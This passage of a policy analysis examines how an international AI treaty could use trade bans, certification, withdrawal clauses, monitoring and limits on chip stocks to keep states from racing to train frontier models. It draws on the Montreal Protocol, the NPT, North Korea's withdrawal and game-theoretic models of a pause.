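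A country that only uses AI has little power to do harm by itself, and cutting its hospitals and schools off from AI would achieve almost nothing. But there would be many such countries, and smugglers could route chips through any of them. An exception like the Montreal Protocol's would suit these countries well. They could keep their access to chips and services without joining, provided they registered large clusters and licensed any re-export of chips. A government with few officials could meet these conditions with some help and extra time.

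### Why pressure would not move the United States or China

The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at roughly 75%, China's at 15% and the EU's at about 5%. If the United States stayed out of the treaty, a ban on trade with it would cut members off from most of the world's AI capacity and would probably hurt them more than it hurt the United States.

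America's allies have some leverage. American chip designers depend on TSMC's factories in Taiwan and on Dutch machines from ASML, and a joint embargo by their suppliers would do serious damage. But Taiwan, Japan and South Korea rely on the United States for their defence, and American companies are among these suppliers' biggest customers. These governments therefore seem unlikely to use that leverage together.

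Trade threats have changed American policy before. Barrett describes how the United States put tariffs on imported steel in 2002 and lost the resulting case at the World Trade Organization (WTO). The European Union prepared tariffs on politically sensitive goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, a state that could decide the next presidential election. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to start. But protecting steelmakers was worth little to the United States compared with leading in AI. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) quotes President Trump: "whoever wins AI wins". A government that believes this has a compliance cost well above 9 in the example.

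China has less to lose from an embargo because the United States has restricted its access to the best chips since 2022. *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, notes that within a year of tighter controls, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was making advanced 7-nanometre chips for a Huawei phone. Lee's *Why the U.S. and China can't hit the brakes on AI* cites a Stanford University report that the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7% in March 2026. Other countries would hesitate to join an embargo. McFaul's *How To Manage Tech Competition with China* argues that developing countries that rely on Chinese goods and investment will not divide themselves into rival economic blocs.

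The United States and China each want a treaty mainly to restrain the other, and no group of smaller countries can provide that restraint. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that China would have a strong incentive to agree if AI became seriously destabilising and the United States slowed down and offered mutual audits. Trade rules become useful once both countries have joined. By The Korea Times' figures, the members would then hold about 90% of the world's AI computing capacity, and most other countries would have good reason to join.

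If the two powers stay outside the treaty, smaller countries can still put pressure on companies. An American developer might accept the safety conditions of LaForge and Orr's middle-power coalition to keep its European and Indian customers, even if its government never signed anything.

### How outsiders could get around a ban

A chip embargo is strongest while members make nearly all the chips. If outsiders can buy from one another, the tipping point in the example rises from four countries to seven. Their chips need not be as good as Nvidia's. If an outsider's chips were a third as fast as an H100, a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 96,000 of them instead of 32,000 H100s. The run would cost more and use more electricity, but a determined government could pay for it.

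Smuggling already happens on a large scale. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Its middle estimate was 140,000, more than four times the number needed for that run, although many buyers would have shared them. A treaty register that followed each chip from the factory would help more than tougher export laws, because it would show which buyer had lost track of its chips.

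Customs controls cannot stop countries outside the treaty from downloading openly released AI models. Scher and colleagues mention two such models, DeepSeek-R1 from China and gpt-oss-120B from OpenAI. They put the training compute at about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP respectively, several times the limit they propose for new models. A country cut off from foreign AI services could run these models on its own chips, which would weaken the threat of cutting it off. It could also train them further. Members could agree not to release stronger models openly, but the existing ones would remain in circulation.

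### Trade law and fairness

WTO rules generally forbid a member to treat goods from one member worse than the same goods from another. Article XX of the WTO's main agreement on goods allows exceptions to protect human life or health and to conserve natural resources. *Using Trade Provisions to Make Environmental Agreements More Dynamic* notes that Article XX might cover trade measures in environmental treaties. No government has challenged the Montreal Protocol's trade bans at the WTO.

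A trade dispute over shrimp is the most useful precedent. In 1998 WTO judges ruled against an American ban on shrimp from countries that did not require nets designed to spare sea turtles. They accepted the aim, but objected that the United States had negotiated with only some exporters and had insisted on its own method of protecting turtles. The United States then began to accept other methods that worked equally well, and in 2001 the judges allowed the ban to continue. An AI treaty would have a better chance of surviving a similar case if it exempted non-parties that followed its rules from its trade restrictions.

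Article XXI allows exceptions for national security, including for nuclear materials and emergencies in international relations. Governments would probably rely on it to stop chip sales to a country building a frontier model. They would find it much harder to justify cutting off software for a peaceful country's hospitals.

Whether or not it is legal, a ban would put pressure on countries that had no say in the rules. Perfil's *El lastre geopolítico de la gobernanza de la IA* makes this complaint about the Global Partnership on AI, which is supposedly open to any country but requires new members to endorse principles written by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The article also reports that the AI cooperation organisation China proposed in 2025 now has 38 countries and aims to help developing countries adopt the technology. Unfairness could therefore weaken a treaty, because countries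 that resent its terms may have another supplier.

A treaty with few original members could reduce resentment among countries outside it by giving those that join later a vote on changes and by publishing the exact conditions for trade. It should also give places that cannot join a way to trade with members. Taiwan's disputed status might prevent it from ratifying, so a strict ban on trade with non-parties could cut members off from their main supplier of AI chips.

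### What AI proposals would do to outsiders

Scher and colleagues propose the strictest approach to non-parties. Article I of their draft would let only parties own or operate chips and chip factories that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. Parties would have to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable efforts to stop the development of superintelligence in non-party states. They would start with export controls on chips and chip-making equipment, then turn to the sanctions described in the previous section. Scher and colleagues expect a coalition led by the United States and China to attract nearly every other country, partly by offering security and access to AI infrastructure.

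They defend these terms by pointing to the countries that built nuclear weapons outside the NPT. They think a single superintelligence built by an outsider would be as dangerous as a large nuclear war. If that is right, an embargo that only delays an outsider is not enough. But Article I makes no exception for a non-party that follows every rule. Without that exception, the treaty lacks the Montreal Protocol's best answer to the charge of unfairness, and Taiwan's position is unclear.

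Trager, Harack and Reuel (2023) would use the certification scheme mentioned earlier to tie trade to how a country regulates AI, rather than to whether it has signed the treaty. Countries certified for their rules on civilian AI could ban imports of goods whose supply chains involved AI from uncertified countries, and stop exporting specialised hardware to those countries. Certification could depend on applying these trade rules, so a country that kept trading with an uncertified one would risk losing its own certification. That would help with the credibility problem in Barrett's example, where each member is tempted to make exceptions. However, the import ban would be hard to enforce, for the same reason that the ozone parties gave up on restricting imports of goods made with CFCs.

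Trager (2026) returned to the idea in his December essay for *Foreign Affairs*, with the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) as his main model. The G7 created it in 1989 with a short paragraph in a summit declaration, without a treaty. It reviews whether countries' laws and regulators stop money laundering, and puts those that fail on a grey list or a black list. Members must apply extra checks to transactions with blacklisted countries. Banks that handle a risky customer badly can face fines of billions of dollars and lose the partners they need to process dollar payments, so many stop doing business in those countries. The task force has grown from 16 members to 40, and about 200 countries and territories have promised to apply its standards. Fortune (2026) also prefers this model to nuclear control, because banks, like AI developers, are private competitors that operate across borders.

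Trager's AI body would work in much the same way. Its members would agree on standards, such as outside safety evaluations and a ban on releasing models that pose serious biological risks. It would read each country's laws to check whether they included these standards. Members would then trade AI technology only with countries that passed. If a country failed, the Netherlands could withhold chip-making machines, Germany could withhold optical equipment, and South Korea could withhold memory chips. Companies that rent out computing power would supply data to help monitor compliance. Trager thinks that governments could set up such a body within months and that it could update its standards quickly, as the FATF did within weeks of the 11 September 2001 attacks.

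He expects the United States and China to join, especially if their trading partners do. Even limited trade pressure could be enough to persuade them, because the body he proposes would require much less than a cap on training, and neither country would have to admit foreign inspectors or give up its lead. These light requirements are also the plan's main weakness, because a government could pass exemplary laws for companies while running a secret project of its own.

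The financial model has also failed against determined states. Iran and North Korea have spent years on the black list without changing course. Much of the model's force comes from banks' need for dollars, so it depends on American cooperation. An AI list would probably work well on countries that host chips or buy AI services, but poorly on a government set on building a frontier model.

### Coalitions against a rival

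Governments already use chips as leverage, but mainly to stay ahead of a competitor. American rules on chip exports have also changed so often that foreign governments can hardly plan around them. The Atlantic Council traces these rules from a 2018 law that closed gaps in export controls. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China, in coordination with the Netherlands and Japan. In January 2025 it sorted all countries into three tiers with different access to AI chips. India, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates were in the middle tier and objected to terms that would keep them at least a generation behind. The Trump administration withdrew the tiers later that year, and in December 2025 Trump said he would allow sales of some advanced chips to China.

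Also in December 2025, the United States launched Pax Silica, a group of countries that cooperate on the AI supply chain, from minerals to data centres. Members tend to contribute something the group needs, such as South Korea's chip factories or Qatar's money and energy. In November 2026 the United States and nine other members signed a declaration on protecting this supply chain, VOA reported. The nine were Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. They promised to work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technologies that could threaten national security. China's foreign ministry replied that it opposed closed and exclusive groups.

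Pax Silica resembles a group of countries applying a treaty's trade rules, but its purpose is different. Under the Montreal Protocol, a non-party could end the trade ban against it by meeting the same limits as the parties. Nobody has offered China advanced American chips in exchange for limiting its training runs. In Barrett's example, a country that joined but remained under the ban would lose 3 and regain no trade, so it would never join. Such a coalition can slow a rival down, but it gives the rival no reason to accept limits.

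Some of the group's work would still be useful to a treaty. Customs services that learn to work together to trace smuggled chips could later help run a register. A treaty's trade rules would need both the Netherlands and Taiwan, which control the most important steps in making chips. Both cooperate with Pax Silica but had not signed up to it when the Atlantic Council described its membership. The larger change would be for the members to accept limits on their own training and offer chips on the same terms to any country that also accepted limits, including China.

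## Planning for withdrawal and for growing stocks of computing power

A country that joins an AI treaty, builds up a large stock of chips and then leaves would be in a much stronger position than one that never joined. The drafters therefore have to decide how a party may leave, how much warning it must give and what happens to its chips.

### The exit clauses

Article X of the NPT lets a party leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardized its supreme interests. It must give three months' notice to the other parties and the UN Security Council and state what those events are, but nobody has to approve the statement.

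A party can leave the Montreal Protocol without giving a reason, but it must wait longer. According to UNEP's *Article 19*, a party can give notice only after four years under the first CFC limit, and its withdrawal takes effect a year after the UN receives the notice. The limit began in July 1989 for developed countries, so the founding members among them could leave in July 1994 at the earliest. For developing countries, whose freeze began ten years later, the earliest date was 2004. The 1987 wording, in an older version of UNEP's *Article 19*, already gave developing countries this later starting point. The Vienna Convention has similar withdrawal terms, also published as UNEP's *Article 19*, and a country that leaves the Convention also leaves the Convention's protocols.

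Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, compares these clauses with those of other treaties. The table shows a selection.

| Treaty | Notice | Must the state give a reason? | Who has left? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | Two years, with no exit before the end of 1936 | No | Japan gave notice in 1934, which ended the treaty for everyone |
| NPT (1968) | Three months | Yes | North Korea, though other parties dispute it |
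| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Six months | Yes | The United States, in 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Three months | Yes | Nobody |
| Montreal Protocol (1987) | One year, after four years of obligations | No | Nobody |
| Paris climate agreement (2015) | One year, after three years in force | No | The United States, twice |

None of the treaties Finke surveyed sets conditions under which its purpose would be achieved and its limits could end. Their exit clauses mainly cover a state that wants to leave early.

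### Why nobody has left the Montreal Protocol

The exit clause cannot explain why the Montreal Protocol has kept all its parties. The Paris Agreement has nearly the same clause, and the United States has left the agreement twice.

A better explanation is that a country would have very little to gain from leaving the Protocol and something to lose. It would face the trade bans unless it kept to the limits anyway, and a developing country would also lose its payments from the Multilateral Fund. A factory that had already switched to substitutes would have little reason to go back to CFCs. Countries also had easier ways to avoid a duty they disliked. They could decline to ratify an amendment, ask for an essential-use exemption or, like Russia, miss a deadline and negotiate a new one.

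An AI treaty could copy the Montreal Protocol's trade bans and payments, but the gain from leaving would probably grow with time. A country that had obeyed a training limit for five years would own more chips than when it joined, and could use them to train a much better model than it could have trained at the start.

### North Korea's exit from the NPT

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985, partly because the Soviet Union had promised it nuclear power stations, which it never received. The next year it started up a small reactor of its own at Yongbyon. It did not let the IAEA begin full inspections until 1992, and the inspectors soon found signs that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared.

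The agency asked to inspect two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused, and on 12 March 1993 it gave notice that it was leaving the treaty. It suspended the notice in June, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. Under a 1994 deal with the United States, North Korea froze the reactor and its plutonium plant in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. About 8,000 used fuel rods stayed in the country under IAEA monitoring.

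The deal collapsed in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December and announced its withdrawal on 10 January 2003, effective the next day. It claimed it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993, and cited American hostility and an IAEA resolution. It then extracted plutonium from the fuel rods, by most estimates at least 25 kilograms, or about three significant quantities. It tested a bomb on 9 October 2006, 45 months after announcing its withdrawal.

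The Security Council took no action over the withdrawal and imposed sanctions only after the test. As Finke notes, many other parties still do not recognise the withdrawal, but their objection has had no practical effect on the weapons programme.

North Korea gained time as a party to the NPT, but little technology, since it built the reactor without foreign suppliers and later bought centrifuge equipment from a Pakistani smuggling network. The 1994 freeze stopped it from making more plutonium but left the fuel rods where it could use them as soon as the inspectors had gone. A pause on AI training that left every chip in place would have the same weakness. The danger could be greater with AI, because many proposals would also reward members with chips or computing power for joining.

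### How quickly a party could train a forbidden model

The break-out time for an AI treaty depends on how many chips the departing state has and how ready they are:

break-out time = preparation + size of the run ÷ (chips × operations per chip per day)

At 40% of its top speed, an H100 performs about 3.5 × 10^19 operations a day. One million H100 equivalents could therefore complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in about 29 days, and two million in a little over 14. Both times are much shorter than the three months' notice the NPT requires for withdrawal, and even 320,000 chips would need only 90 days. The world already has more than 20 million advanced AI chips, so a stock of one million is realistic for a leading country.

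These times leave out preparation, since they assume that the chips are intact and connected by fast links, and that power, code and data are ready. If owners had kept their chips in small, separate pods, engineers would first have to rewire them. If this took 60 days, one million chips would need 89 days in total and two million would need about 74, so doubling the stock would save only about two weeks. Strict rules on cabling could therefore add more delay than a modest cut in the number of chips.

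The run itself could also take longer. A cluster of a million chips would have frequent faults, and if it reached only 20% of its top speed, the run would take about 58 days. The developer would probably also need to run smaller experiments beforehand and do further work on the model afterwards. But if training methods had become three times as efficient during the treaty, the departing state could train the same model in about ten days.

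A notice period helps only if inspectors stay until it ends. A state with a million chips that obeyed the treaty until the notice period ended would finish the training run about four months after giving notice. If it expelled the inspectors on the first day, as North Korea in effect did, it could finish three runs before the notice expired.

### How long should the treaty last?

Finke considers both how a state may leave an agreement and when the agreement should loosen its limits. Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China have accepted a cap on training compute, and that less advanced countries have not yet joined. Finke also assumes that the parties cannot switch off each other's chips.

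Finke uses four criteria to grade seven possible conditions for raising the cap. The most important criterion is how well a condition would track the real danger. The others are how much freedom it would leave each state, how clearly the parties could tell whether they had met it, and whether earlier treaties offer a precedent. A fixed end date is clear, but it would arrive whether or not AI had become safe, and developers who expected the cap to end could prepare for that date. Progress in safety research and in society's readiness tracks the danger best but is harder to judge. None of the seven conditions gets top marks on all four criteria.

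Finke therefore recommends a five-year agreement. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap. These would cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society, and would need the parties' approval. If the parties could not agree, they could extend the treaty for two years or let it end. The restrictions would apply from the first day, whereas the Vienna Convention postponed restrictions.

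A party could also leave after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. Finke imagines a country outside the treaty that has acquired enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and is starting to build a data centre. The fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a party that gave notice at once could resume training before the outsider caught up. If there were no such country, Finke would omit the withdrawal clause. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, states generally cannot leave a treaty that has no exit clause unless all the parties agree.

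The four months are reasonable for that scenario, but Finke gives less attention to a party that leaves because it wants to get ahead. Such a party would already have data centres, so construction times would not slow it down. The five-year limit also favours whichever country wants the treaty to end, because that country only has to refuse an extension. A cap that stayed in force until the parties agreed to raise it would be safer, though some governments might then refuse to sign.

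### Why a pause may become harder to keep

The break-out calculation uses a fixed number of chips. Gan examines what happens if the number keeps growing during a pause. In the model, a leader and a follower six months behind both stop trying to make AI more capable but continue safety research. Their computing power doubles every six months. Gan assumes that quadrupling computing power only doubles the speed of research, so the follower's own research could go twice as fast after a year.

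The time a cheating follower needs to catch up therefore falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 after two. These figures cover a whole research programme, whereas the 29 days above cover a single training run. The capability gap stays the same, but the leader has less time each year to notice and respond.

Gan then asks whether the two countries would pay for enough monitoring to deter a secret advance. Each country gets 2.5 points if both comply and 1.0 if both race. A country that advances secretly gets 3.2 if the other does not respond in time. If inspectors catch the advance in time, the other country resumes its own programme and both end up racing.

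Let *w* be the number of months in which a response would still work, and *m* the rate at which inspectors find secret programmes, per month. The chance that they miss one for the whole period is e^(−mw). Complying is the better choice if:

2.5 ≥ 1.0 + 2.2 × e^(−mw), or mw ≥ 0.383

Monitoring takes 27 × *m* points from each country. Neither will give up more than the 1.5 points it gains from cooperation, so *m* can be at most about 0.056. The response time *w* must then be at least 0.383 ÷ 0.056, or about 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time falls to that level 18.9 months into the pause. After that, the monitoring needed to deter cheating would take more points from the countries than they gain from the agreement.

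That date changes a great deal with the assumptions.

| Change to Gan's example | How long cooperation can last |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months, when the scheduled end of the pause is too close for cheating to succeed |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It cannot start |
| The leader needs two months to respond | 10.9 months |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 months |
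| Both countries do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader and no longer relies on copying it | It cannot start |

Equal safety research helps because it makes cooperation less risky and therefore worth more. The last row is more worrying for a treaty between the United States and China. A follower that has the same computing power but is still six months behind would catch up in 4.4 months. Halving the cost of monitoring would make an agreement possible even in that case, at least at the start.

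Greater danger does not always make the agreement easier to keep. In one version, Gan uses the underlying scenario's much higher risks, with an 80% chance of catastrophe if both countries race. At first, the leader would rather stay paused than respond to cheating by joining such a dangerous race. The follower knows this, so the leader's threat to resume does not deter it from cheating. Six months of safety research make the race less dangerous and the threat credible, but monitoring becomes too expensive about four months later.

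Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs as illustrations, so 18.9 months is not a forecast. The example also leaves a lot of risk, because at the start of the pause monitoring has only a 32% chance of catching a secret advance in time. That is enough to deter cheating in the model, but it would not meet Nitze's standard for effective verification. Reducing the chance of a miss to 10% would cost each country about 5.2 points, more than three times what it gains from cooperation.

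The model also assumes that a temporary lead is decisive. In the baseline, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader, but the leader resumes on schedule after 36 months and still reaches the most advanced level first. If only that final level matters, cheating would not benefit the follower. The model's inspectors never raise a false alarm, which makes the agreement look easier to keep than it would be.

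The general conclusion is more convincing than the dates. If computing power keeps growing, a pause that is safe in its first year may not be safe in its third. This is a serious problem for the five-year pause in Plan A, the AI Futures Project proposal that Gan tested. But Gan assumes this growth will continue, and a treaty could try to stop it.

### What could slow a rapid exit

The two older treaties have tried some of the possible remedies, but neither has tried all of them.

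| Remedy | NPT | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Longer notice | Three months | One year, after four years of obligations |
| Return or disable equipment on exit | Not in the treaty, but in some supply agreements | No |
| Keep stocks in several countries | Not in the treaty, though some countries do it | No |
| Limit production | No limit on civilian nuclear material under safeguards | Yes, the main control |
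| Review the rules regularly | Every five years | Yearly meetings, with expert assessments at least every four years |

Scher and colleagues would require 12 months' notice, three times as long as Finke recommends. This gives the other parties more time to negotiate or prepare, but a party facing a fast-moving outsider would have to wait a year to respond. The treaty could let the parties vote to suspend the limits sooner if inspectors confirmed that an outsider was training a forbidden model. A long notice period would still not restrain a government willing to ignore it.

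The draft by Scher and colleagues would therefore also require the departing state, during the 12 months, to hand over its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment or make them permanently unusable while officials watched. Scher and colleagues say they found no real precedent for this in other treaties' exit clauses. Nuclear trade offers a partial one. Since 1978 the United States has generally required a right to demand its nuclear exports back if the buyer tests a bomb or ends safeguards, and in 2009 the Security Council encouraged all suppliers to ask for a similar right. But a state that leaves a treaty to use its chips is unlikely to give them up.

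Remote control would depend less on that state's cooperation. Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's clusters, or that several countries could jointly license every new chip. The licences would have to be short. If they lasted two weeks, one million chips could complete almost half of a 10^27 FLOP training run after the other countries stopped renewing them, and two million could nearly finish it. Weekly licences would halve the amount of training possible. The switches would be politically difficult to accept, since a rival could also use them to shut down hospitals and banks that depended on AI. *How to Catch a GPU*, which examines technical ways to enforce AI agreements, does not address such questions of sovereignty.

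A less drastic option, which Scher and colleagues also mention, is to keep important AI infrastructure in third countries that could seize it if its owner left the treaty. If a state with two million chips kept only 200,000 at home, it would need about 145 days for the 10^27 run instead of two weeks. Japan's plutonium is a rough nuclear parallel. At the end of 2023 Japan owned about 44 tonnes of separated plutonium, but about four-fifths was in Britain and France, which had processed Japan's used fuel. The arrangement came from commercial contracts, but it also kept most of the plutonium out of Japan's immediate reach. The United States and China would find it much harder to trust other countries with most of their computing power. Smaller countries might accept it in return for guaranteed access.

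Limits on chip production would slow the growth that drives Gan's result. Suppose a country starts with one million chips. If its stock doubles every year, after three years it has eight million and could finish the 10^27 run in less than four days. If the treaty holds growth to 20% a year, the country has about 1.7 million and needs almost 17 days. Production limits have the best record of any remedy, since they are how the Montreal Protocol ended most CFC use. They would also be expensive, because ordinary customers use the same chips, and they would not reduce the existing stock unless production fell below the rate at which old chips wear out.

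The treaty would also need frequent reviews. Scher and colleagues propose a conference every three years because AI changes faster than nuclear technology, but in Gan's baseline example cooperation would fail after 18.9 months, before the first conference. Inspection deadlines would also have to shorten over time. A 12-month deadline for detecting cheating would be adequate at the start, but if a follower started cheating a year later and inspectors took ten months to notice, the follower would already have caught up even though the inspectors met the deadline. The drafters could tie the deadline to the declared chip stock, so that inspections would automatically become more frequent as the stock grew.
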